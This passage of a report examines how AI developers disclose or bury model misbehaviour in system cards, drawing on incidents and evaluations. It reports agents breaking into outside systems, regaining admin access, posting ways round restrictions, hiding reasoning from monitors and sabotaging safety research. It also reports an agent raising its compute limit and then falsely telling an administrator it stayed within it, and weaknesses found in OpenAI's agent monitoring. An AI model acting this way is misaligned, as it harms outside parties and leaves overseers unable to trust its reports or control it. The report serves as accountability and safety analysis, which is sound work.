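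### Models that no card covers

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. System cards accompany launches, so this model might never have had one. If a developer knows about such a model's behaviour and publishes nothing, the behaviour is unreported, even though it wasn't left out of a system card.

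Unreleased models can harm people outside the company, as happened at Hugging Face. Their behaviour can also be evidence about later models. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour). Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about Astra, but it gives OpenAI a reason to check Astra for the same behaviour and to explain to readers why it checked.

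In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some sources described tests in which the models had been difficult or at times impossible to control, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the report.

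So many sources make it unlikely that the story rests on one disgruntled employee. But the summary gives no model names or rates, and an explanation that misleads a monitor could be anything from a careless simplification to a deliberate lie. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. In the replies IBTimes UK quotes, neither company disputes the description of the models' behaviour or says what it will tell the public about models it keeps internal.

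Developers can publish such information without releasing a model. Anthropic's July account of its own break-ins covered an unreleased research model, and most of OpenAI's September cases concern models that the public can't use. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that it now has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model. Each run of this evaluation will produce results that the company could publish, even if it never releases the model.

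### When withholding is justified

The risk of misuse can justify keeping some details of an incident secret, but a developer can usually describe the behaviour without revealing the method. Agents that get past restrictions leave behind methods that work and sometimes other people's passwords. OpenAI told the maker of its file-store software about a security flaw on 6 July, weeks before describing the flaw in public. But an attacker would have learned very little from a statement that agents had used a public website to share test answers and ways round OpenAI's restrictions. The statement might have led curious people to read the posts on DseWiki, but OpenAI could have contacted the site's moderator first.

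Other organisations involved in an incident may need time to secure their systems, or may not want to be named. OpenAI's August report calls one affected company only "Organization 1", and readers can still follow what the agents did. In the wiki incident, the main outside party was a volunteer-edited site whose moderator was already trying to remove the posts, and an explanation from OpenAI would probably have helped. OpenAI said on 5 September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. That could justify a delay in naming those parties, but not in disclosing that the behaviour had occurred.

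A developer might also want to finish its investigation before it publishes, since early explanations are sometimes wrong. In July Anthropic misjudged why its models had attacked real systems, and it corrected itself in September, but its July account was right that the attacks had happened. A developer can report an event promptly and leave its cause open. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face attack. It went public within a day of linking its agents to the attack and published the technical details five weeks later. OpenAI's new rules for misalignment also allow an initial notice before an investigation ends.

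Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four people are right, OpenAI can't fairly blame its silence about the wiki on an unfinished investigation that its own staff held back. If OpenAI is right, the Hugging Face attack may have left investigators with little time for anything else, though a short notice about the wiki would not have taken much of their time.

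Some findings are also too minor to publish. If a developer reported every odd thing its models did in training, readers would struggle to pick out the serious ones. A reasonable person might have left the October and January uploads out of a system card, since they happened on two occasions and, by OpenAI's account, harmed nobody. A month of posting on someone else's website is much harder to call minor, especially when a moderator was trying to stop it.

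Developers can give sensitive findings to a regulator while they decide what to publish. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not tell reporters when the report had arrived. If OpenAI sent it before 4 September, the Commission knew about the incident before the public did. Otherwise, the Commission may have learned about the wiki from the press.

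## Behaviours disclosed where few readers would find them

A developer can publish a finding and still leave most readers unaware of it. A finding is buried if someone who read only the summary and the headline claims, including the launch announcement, would miss it or believe the opposite.

A safety report can state a general risk prominently but bury a more precise finding about it. In the executive summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. A customer can't tell from this whether the model is more reckless than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier public model. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". But in a test of destructive behaviour in coding, described from page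 132 of the card, Mythos 5 did significantly worse than Opus 4.8.

### How a finding gets buried

The executive summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card takes up two of its 319 pages. Reading the whole card at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours, so most people will look up a few topics in the contents list. Whether they find a result therefore depends as much on its heading as on its page number. On page 40, in a chapter on AI research ability, Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. The case is listed among examples of how the model falls short of human researchers. Someone looking for dishonesty would probably turn to the honesty tests, about a hundred pages later.

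An average can hide a bad result even when every statement in the report is true. Suppose the bookkeeping model forges documents in 8 percent of long jobs and never in short ones, and long jobs make up 5 percent of the test. The overall rate is then 0.4 percent. Anthropic avoided this problem in its tests on suicide and self-harm by reporting single messages and longer conversations separately. Mythos 5 gave a harmless reply to 99.67 percent of risky single messages, but without a system prompt it responded appropriately in only 54 percent of longer conversations.

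Developers also change what they report. Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page) has a second part, in which the user is the attacker. In a footnote on page 91, Anthropic explains that it no longer reports that part because the section is about attacks by third parties. The reason is plausible, but in the executive summary Anthropic highlights the best result yet on this benchmark without mentioning the narrower scope. Readers who find the footnote can tell that the second part is unreported, but not whether Anthropic still ran it or whether the result got worse.

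A developer can also admit a general risk but leave out the case that would make readers take it seriously, as OpenAI did in its footnote to Congress about unspecified activities in May and June. Anthropic says in its summary that Mythos 5 can be reckless, but readers have to reach page 117 to learn that in one simulated session the model found another employee's access credential, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway to submit code under that person's name.

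### The Simula analysis

The fullest study of buried disclosures in a system card is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. In their view, the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model too favourably is that it reported three safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

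The card itself bears this out for two of the three.

| Result in the body of the card | Page | What Anthropic says in the executive summary | Buried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 continued sabotaging safety research in 14% of runs, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8 | 130 | Nothing on sabotage; alignment "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Prompt injections in a web browser succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, against 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 | 97 | Nothing on browsers; "broadly comparably" to both models | Yes |
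| Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of long conversations about self-harm, against 70% for Mythos Preview | 79 | "Some regressions" | No |

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 as a research agent inside an AI company, and the model never sabotaged anything when it started its work from scratch. The 14 percent sabotage figure comes only from a separate test, in which the institute gave the model a made-up record showing that it had already begun to sabotage safety research, and checked whether it would carry on. Simula leaves out that condition and describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions, so its readers will think the model is more dangerous than the evidence supports.

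On page 100, among the key findings of the alignment chapter, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 will "more readily" continue misaligned actions that someone has written into its history, and that it does not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". Few readers would guess from "more readily" that the rate had risen sevenfold. The institute accepts that a model may never encounter such a history in real use, but still calls the increase "noteworthy", partly because a model might begin with a small lapse and then escalate.

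The browser result is the stronger case because the headline claims would lead readers to believe the opposite of what the test found. Anthropic begins its prompt injection results by calling Fable 5, which is built on the same model as Mythos 5, its "most robust generally-available model". Six pages later, it reports that attacks through a browser succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, with the safeguards then in use. The executive summary mentions the coding and computer use tests, where Mythos 5 scored between the two earlier models, but not the browser test, where it scored below both. In response to the browser result, Anthropic developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and said it was planning to deploy them.

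Simula's criticism is least fair on self-harm. Anthropic disclosed the regression in its summary. A commenter discussing the card on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the sentence and called it "wild" that somebody had judged the regression acceptable. The size of the regression is uncertain because each of the two percentages has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. Anthropic also says in the summary that changes to the system prompt on its own website "largely" dealt with the problem, but does not mention that the prompt worked less well against one behaviour, in which the model endorses self-harm as an effective way of coping.

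Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards the problem as common to the leading developers. It regards difficulty in verifying results as a common problem too. Outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because they depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also found that, of 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 19 organisations, 202 lacked at least one of two basic settings an outsider would need to repeat the test.

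Simula says that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' models, and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. However, Simula says that Anthropic has stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

A summary can also differ from the body by mistake. For about two weeks, until 25 June, the executive summary gave the model's alignment risk as "low", while the assessment in the body was "very low".

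Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the chapter misrepresented or left out anything important. The model judged the chapter fair and noted that it included the UK institute's most critical conclusions in full. Anthropic thought the review slightly too positive. This check is designed to catch unreported findings, so a finding on page 130 would pass even if the executive summary didn't mention it.

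### Measuring burial

Medical researchers have for years counted something similar, which they call spin, meaning language or emphasis that could mislead readers about a trial's results. In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published a method for identifying it, which *“Spin” in wound care research* describes. They took 72 journal papers on randomised trials that had found no statistically significant difference on their primary outcome, the main result the trial was designed to measure. Spin is easier to identify in these papers because an accurate summary has to convey that the trial did not show the hoped-for benefit. Boutron's team found spin in the abstracts of 49 papers (68 percent) and in the main text of 44 (61 percent).

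A later study, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, repeated the exercise on 93 heart trials from six leading journals and found spin in 57 percent of abstracts and 67 percent of main texts. The two studies disagree on whether spin is more common in abstracts or main texts, but both found it in more than half of the papers. Those papers had all appeared in journals, while system cards don't go through a journal's peer review.

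Some types of spin closely resemble practices in system cards. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 reports of trials in myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common type, found in 20 reports, was optimistic language about unfavourable results. Five reports claimed without support that two treatments were equivalent. OpenAI took a similar risk when it called GPT-5.5 Instant "comparable" to its predecessor.

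Counting cases of spin does not show why they occurred. Boutron and colleagues wrote that spin may result from ignorance, unconscious bias or deliberate deceit. Disclosing a behaviour where few readers would find it may have the same causes.

The method would need one change for system cards, because a trial has a primary outcome chosen in advance, while a card has hundreds of results and none is officially the main one. A researcher could instead list every measure on which the new model did significantly worse than the previous one, then ask people who had seen only the summary and launch post whether they thought the model had got better, worse or stayed the same on each. The share of regressions they missed would be the card's burial rate. The two out of three in the table above is not a burial rate, because Simula picked those regressions for the way Anthropic had presented them.

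The readers would also have to give their answers separately, because much can otherwise rest on judgement. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), for example, audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about how well people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Two of its authors assigned scores from 1 to 5 with only the end points defined, and they describe the resulting rankings as "indicative rather than definitive".

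### Long reports and the press

Critics often blame length. flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Fable* calls the 319-page card "bloated", but concedes that it is more internally consistent than the card for Mythos Preview. Readers are more likely to miss a finding in a long card, but a card can also be long because the developer was candid. Anthropic printed the UK institute's conclusions, including the unfavourable ones, and its own browser figures. Findings are harder to overlook in a seven-page card like xAI's for Grok 4 Fast, but such a card has little room for them. If developers responded to complaints about length by cutting the body of their cards, some findings that are now hard to find would go unreported, and neither Simula nor any other outsider could find them.

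A better remedy is to leave the body long and change the summary. One more sentence on page 4 could have disclosed the browser result. Anthropic did something like this in the opening pages of its next card for these models, in September. It said there that it had raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low because it was more uncertain after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

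Journalists and specialist readers sometimes find what a poor summary leaves out. The original Fable 5 card disclosed a safeguard that would detect requests for help with developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. Anthropic explains its new safeguards on pages 13 and 14, though Fortune (2026) described this one as "buried in a 319-page safety document". It was easy to miss because the executive summary mentions only protections in "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". AI researchers and other users found the passage anyway and protested. Willison (2026) reports that two days after the launch, Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. He would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

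This finding probably spread partly because it affected AI researchers, who are among the few people likely to read a system card closely in its first days. It probably also helped that they could explain their complaint in one sentence, as anyone can with the blackmail result for Claude Opus 4, and that Anthropic could give them most of what they wanted within days, without retraining the model.

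The sabotage result affects no particular group of users, and it is hard to explain accurately without describing the made-up record, which even Simula left out. The browser result is simple enough to explain, but it is on page 97, and very few of the people at risk, who are ordinary users of browser agents, will read that far.

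## How outsiders can tell the causes apart

An outsider who catches a model misbehaving can usually study only the model, the developer's publications and what other people have reported. These sources often show whether the behaviour is missing from the card, and sometimes whether the developer ran a test that should have revealed it.

Suppose an accountant at a firm that uses the bookkeeping model finds a forged receipt, and the developer's card doesn't seem to mention forgery. She can make six checks, starting with the easiest.

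### Six checks

An outsider should first search the whole card, including footnotes, appendices and chapters on other subjects, under several names, because a developer might have reported forged receipts as "hallucination", "deception" or "reward hacking". If she finds the behaviour, it is at worst buried. If she doesn't, she can rule out burial, provided she searched the text that readers had at launch, since cards can change later. The online version of OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) now gives its publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released the two models, and includes a section added in April 2026. Its passage on hallucinations is also worded differently from the version Willison (2025) quoted on 21 April 2025. These differences may be harmless, but it is safer to search an archived copy from launch week.

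She then lists the tests in the card and checks whether each one gave the model a chance to forge a receipt and recorded what it did. If any test did both, she can rule out "untested". If none did, "untested" becomes more likely, but the developer may have run tests it never published. Comparing lists between companies doesn't help much, because developers report inconsistent sets of tests. *Evaluation Cards* calls the resulting gaps "extremely difficult to define".

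The third check is to measure how easily she can reproduce the behaviour. She should decide in advance what counts as a forgery, start a new session for every attempt and count the attempts that fail. If the model forges receipts in 30 of 100 ordinary jobs, a developer that tested similar jobs can't have missed it through bad luck, though its grader might have overlooked it. If she needs 2,000 attempts or an elaborate prompt, the developer's clean test result is much easier to believe. She could also run the same jobs on other companies' models to find out whether the developer had reason to expect the problem.

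An outsider who repeats a developer's test has to match the model version and settings as closely as she can, because otherwise her results mean little. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations*, the hallucination rate on one set of factual questions is 49 percent for the August version of GPT-5 and 52 percent for the October version. An outsider who measured 52 percent on the October version would not have shown that a card reporting 49 percent for the August version was wrong. Often the card doesn't contain enough detail for a proper match. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5 percent of the published results it examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases. A modest gap between an outsider's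 figure and the developer's is therefore poor evidence of concealment.

The fifth check is to read the developer's other cards and any outside evaluators' reports. If the previous model's card described forged documents, the developer can't claim that nobody had thought of the problem. A later card may show what the developer learned afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, for example, describes tests for two deceptive habits that the company's earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmations. An outsider could compare the date of that research with the date of the GPT-5.1 card to see whether OpenAI knew about the habits when it published the card.

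Evaluators' own reports matter because a card usually only summarises their work, and the evaluators may change their interpretation. The GPT-5 card says that in Apollo Research's tests, the model took fewer covert actions when it remarked that it was being tested. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* explains that this correlation came from differences between Apollo's test environments. Apollo no longer considers it clear evidence that noticing a test leads GPT-5 to avoid deception, though it still can't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in real use.

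Finally, she can look for later disclosures, court records and accounts from staff. This is the only check likely to show what people inside the company knew. A lawsuit can make internal emails public, and a former employee may describe a meeting. The visits to the German wiki from OpenAI's network were evidence of this kind. A dated document is stronger evidence than a recollection, since former staff can misremember or have a grievance. If a message from before publication discusses the forged receipts, the receipts are unreported, whatever the other checks suggested. Finding no such message is very weak evidence that the company didn't know, because most internal messages never become public.

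### A worked example with assumed numbers

Most of these checks only make a cause more or less likely. Outsiders can combine them using Bayes' rule. They multiply each cause's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that were the true cause, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose the accountant has ruled out burial and starts with a 50 percent probability that the behaviour was untested, 30 percent that it was undetected and 20 percent that it was unreported. She then finds that the forgery is easy to reproduce and that the card lists a test that should have shown it. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

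| | Untested | Undetected | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of easy reproduction, given this cause | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| Probability after the first finding | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| Chance of a listed test that should have shown it, given this cause | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| New product | 0.0075 | 0.0105 | 0.0400 |
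| Probability after both findings | 13% | 18% | 69% |

The behaviour is easy to reproduce, which is strong evidence against "undetected" because a common behaviour should be hard to miss. This also makes "unreported" slightly more likely relative to "untested", since developers are more likely to know about common behaviours. The listed test then makes "untested" unlikely, though the accountant may have misjudged what the test could do.

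The 69 percent probability that the developer kept quiet depends mostly on the weight given to easy reproduction. The odds of unreported against undetected start at 2 to 3. Easy reproduction multiplies them by eight (0.40 divided by 0.05), and the listed test then reduces them a little, to nearly 4 to 1. The factor of eight is hard to defend because "undetected" covers unnoticed behaviours as well as unelicited ones, and ordinary users can easily find some unnoticed behaviours, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

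Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption changed | Untested | Undetected | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 18% | 69% |
| Chance of easy reproduction if undetected is 0.20 instead of 0.05 | 8% | 47% | 45% |
| Chance of an apparently suitable listed test if untested is 0.30 instead of 0.05 | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| Starting probabilities are 60%, 35% and 5% | 29% | 39% | 32% |

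"Unreported" is never more likely than not in the changed versions. For someone who starts out trusting the developer (the last row), the same evidence leaves all three causes about equally plausible.

The method also treats the two findings as independent once the cause is fixed, which is not quite true. If a behaviour is easy to reproduce and a suitable test existed, the test probably brought it out, so most of what remains under "undetected" is behaviour that appeared in the test but went unnoticed. Outsiders mostly find behaviours that are easy to find, but this does not distort the result. If it makes easy reproduction twice as likely under every cause, for example, the final percentages stay the same, because they depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods.

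### Transluce and o3

In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not. OpenAI published o3's system card the same month.

The card comes close to describing this behaviour in its summary of Apollo Research's tests. In one test, an agent had 100 computing credits for a job and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and used it anyway. OpenAI adds that everyday users should be aware of such gaps between what the models say and do.

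Whether the card omits Transluce's finding therefore depends on how broadly one describes the finding. The card does report that o3 sometimes gives a false account of what it did, but this is buried, since the introduction doesn't mention it. That result came from tests in which Apollo gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. The card's chapter on observed safety problems doesn't report that, without such pressure, o3 claims to have done things it never did, which is closer to Transluce's finding.

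OpenAI's hallucination tests could not have shown the narrower behaviour. One asks short factual questions and the other asks about people, so the model has no work to make false claims about. Other tests did give o3 work. METR ran it on long technical tasks and found it trying to cheat in roughly 1 percent of attempts, and OpenAI ran it 16 times on each of more than 100 hacking exercises. An agent that can run commands can also falsely claim to have run one, so the records of these tests may well contain examples. The behaviour may still be untested, because a model with working tools has less reason to invent actions than one that lacks the tools it needs.

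Transluce studied a pre-release version of o3, but OpenAI evidently had not fixed the problem by launch. In thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, users of the released model complain about false statements. One user, Peter Wildeford, writes after a few days' use that o3 tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts. These reports are anecdotes, and many concern false statements in general.

OpenAI supplied better evidence four months later, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and cites Transluce's report. It also gives o3's results on new tests for deceptive answers, which it defines as those that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions.

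| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that can't be overcome: deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools: deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a chart that is missing: deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Questions that should not be answered: share the model correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

These tasks are impossible by design, which encourages a model to make something up, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI also had an AI monitor read o3's written reasoning in a large set of conversations chosen to resemble real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's responses, compared with 2.1 percent for GPT-5. In a separate check, 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct. If that held for real use, someone who studied 100 typical o3 responses would find about four deceptive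 ones. Some of these would be minor, and OpenAI doesn't say in the text how many involved invented actions.

At these rates, "unelicited" is the least likely explanation, because a test that gave o3 an impossible task would almost certainly have brought out the behaviour unless o3 changed a lot after launch. There is a small possibility that it did, since OpenAI took the o3 figures from the latest version of the model.

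The GPT-5 card is less helpful on what OpenAI knew in April. The company built its new training exercises around situations where it "had seen particularly pronounced problems with deception" in earlier reasoning models, but it gives no date. It may have seen these problems before it published the o3 card or in the four months afterwards. OpenAI might have cited Transluce because it learned about the behaviour from Transluce, or because it already knew and wanted a public reference. It did have a way to notice the behaviour, since its researchers had published a paper in March 2025 on catching misbehaviour during training by monitoring a model's written reasoning. Neither card shows whether anyone used this method before launch to look for false claims about o3's actions.

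For the narrower behaviour, "untested", "unnoticed" and "unreported" all remain possible. The evidence for "unreported" is too weak to support the 69 percent that the calculation above gives for a behaviour that is easy to reproduce and that a listed test should have shown. It is doubtful that any listed test was suitable, and OpenAI could easily have missed the behaviour in tests that it scored by whether the model completed the task. It would help most to know when OpenAI's staff first recognised the behaviour, including whether Transluce told them about it before the card came out.

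### What a list of planned tests can add

Medical researchers have a better way to find missing results, because an independent body has a list of the trials companies ran for some drugs. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But Begley notes in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect* that when the older antidepressants came to market, no law required companies to publish those trials where doctors could read them.

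In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the medical literature for papers matching the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 12,564 patients. Of the 74 trials the FDA had on file, 23 had no published results, according to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo, and all but one of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, Begley reports, 33 either went unpublished or appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 percent positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32 percent larger in the published trials than in the full set, according to *Why we need easy access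 to all data from all clinical trials*.

The published trials alone gave little sign that others were missing. Statisticians often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's result against its precision. If small trials with poor results have gone unpublished, one side of the plot tends to look empty. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* applied this method to the published trials of all 12 drugs and found no lopsided plots, although two-thirds of one drug's trials were unpublished. Similarly, a system card can look complete however many results the developer has left out.

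The FDA's files also revealed trials that companies had published misleadingly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 newer trials to Turner's 74 and found ten negative trials that had been published as positive. Their published reports omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Outsiders needed the FDA's reviews to know that these trials had failed by their original standard.

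If a trial is on the FDA's list but has no published result, someone still ran it, so the list rules out the medical equivalent of "untested". It doesn't show who kept the result from readers. *Efficacy Overstated for Antidepressants* (Fraga, 2008) reports Turner as saying that companies or researchers might not have submitted the papers, that journals might have rejected them, or both.

The same approach could work for AI developers. Before running a safety test, a developer would give an independent body a description of the test, the model version and the planned date. If the bookkeeping developer had registered a test on long jobs and its card contained no result, the accountant would know to ask whether the company had cancelled the test or withheld the result. If the developer had registered no suitable test, it would be much more likely that it had never tested for the behaviour.

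But AI tests are easier to keep off a list than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial needs hundreds of patients and many doctors, and the company needs the FDA's approval at the end. An AI developer's staff can run a test in an afternoon and register it only if it went well. A list of planned tests would also miss anything the developer discovered by accident, such as the agents' posts on the German wiki.

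Even in medicine, disclosure rules have not closed the gap. In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Registration requirements had taken effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law had required companies to report trial results. Journals had accurately reported 47 percent of the negative trials, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. The remaining negative trials included five of one drug, vilazodone, that were never published. The update lists no public registry number for any of the five, so someone searching only the public registry could have missed them all. The FDA had them on file because the company had to submit them.

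Some AI researchers already preregister their tests on a small scale, committing to a plan before they run it. On 25 March 2026, researchers filed a test protocol for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), with rules for which future models it would cover. They ran it on the six eligible models that four companies released afterwards, starting with Grok 4.20. They could not have adjusted the test to suit these models, and a reader can check that no eligible model is missing from the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require preregistration, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a forthcoming protocol for AI evaluations called PREP-eval. These efforts show that preregistration is practical, but when outsiders preregister their own tests, readers learn nothing about the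 tests that a developer runs in private.

### Undetected or unreported

Suppose the bookkeeping developer did register its test on long jobs and published a clean result. The accountant then reproduces the forgery in 30 of 100 jobs, using the same version and settings. Everyone at the company may have missed the false receipts, or a tester may have wanted to report them but was overruled. The card, the registry entry and the accountant's results would be the same in both cases.

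Outsiders may be able to use public evidence to confirm that a behaviour was unreported, meaning that the developer knew about it and left it out. But a claim that a behaviour was undetected always rests partly on the developer's word, because no public document can prove that nobody in a large company knew about it. This is a little unfair to companies that really did miss something.

Without guessing at motives, the accountant can still publish the forgery rate, the version she tested and the page of the card that describes the test that should have revealed the forgery. She can also ask the developer when and how its staff first recognised the behaviour. A refusal is weak evidence, since companies decline to answer for many reasons, including legal advice. A specific date is more useful, because the company knows that a former employee or a court document may later contradict it.

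## What inside access and disclosure laws can reveal

To find out whether anyone at the bookkeeping developer recognised the forged receipts, someone has to read its transcripts and memos or talk to its staff. Outsiders get that chance when a developer lets evaluators in, or when a law or court makes it hand over information. The developer may also choose to publish its findings. What the public learns depends heavily on the terms of the access or disclosure.

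### The METR and Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misalignment. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied by OpenAI employees on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

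OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than that summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. In some earlier evaluations they could independently disclose what a company had redacted, but not in this one. They said they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they never meant the pilot to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring.

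Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. AI companies also worry that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. But the public has to rely on OpenAI for the most practical point in the summary, that it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, because METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

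A review like this mainly provides evidence about unnoticed behaviours. It can show that an agent's actions could have escaped OpenAI's monitoring, which makes it more plausible that a behaviour is missing from a system card because nobody noticed it. Readers of the card still can't learn from the review which behaviours went unnoticed.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR had better terms for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which overlapped with the pilot. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states on its first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the paper's conclusions. Readers need this statement because OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the work.

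The public report also marks many of the places where it omits a quotation. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included almost the same statement. But METR's terms have varied. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers at least know that the company had a veto.

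A redaction statement can only cover information that the evaluators saw. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and its agents had stopped editing the German wiki on 22 June. METR could therefore truthfully say that OpenAI had removed nothing important, while people at OpenAI knew about a month of related behaviour that ended four days before the period began. The choice of start date may have been innocent, since OpenAI chose it to include activity leading up to the attack. OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope, so the report could not establish who at the company had known what, or when.

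METR's wish to be invited back also affects what it publishes. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

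Evaluators with good access can still miss things. The three investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI responded when they pointed out gaps in the data, and invited them back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

### Written assurances

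An evaluator can also ask a developer for written statements about things the evaluator can't check. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI for assurances about the model and its training. Some concerned matters that could have made the test results misleading, such as whether training had made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI updated its answers to a similar questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol.

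An evaluator vouches for a redaction statement after seeing the material, whereas an assurance rests on the developer's word. A developer that knows of a behaviour can leave it out of a system card without saying anything false, but if an evaluator asks about it directly, the developer has to disclose it, decline to answer or lie in writing. Assurances are therefore most useful for unreported behaviours, provided the evaluator thinks of the right question. They help little with undetected behaviours, because even an honest developer will unknowingly give a wrong answer.

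### The assessments that began in November 2026

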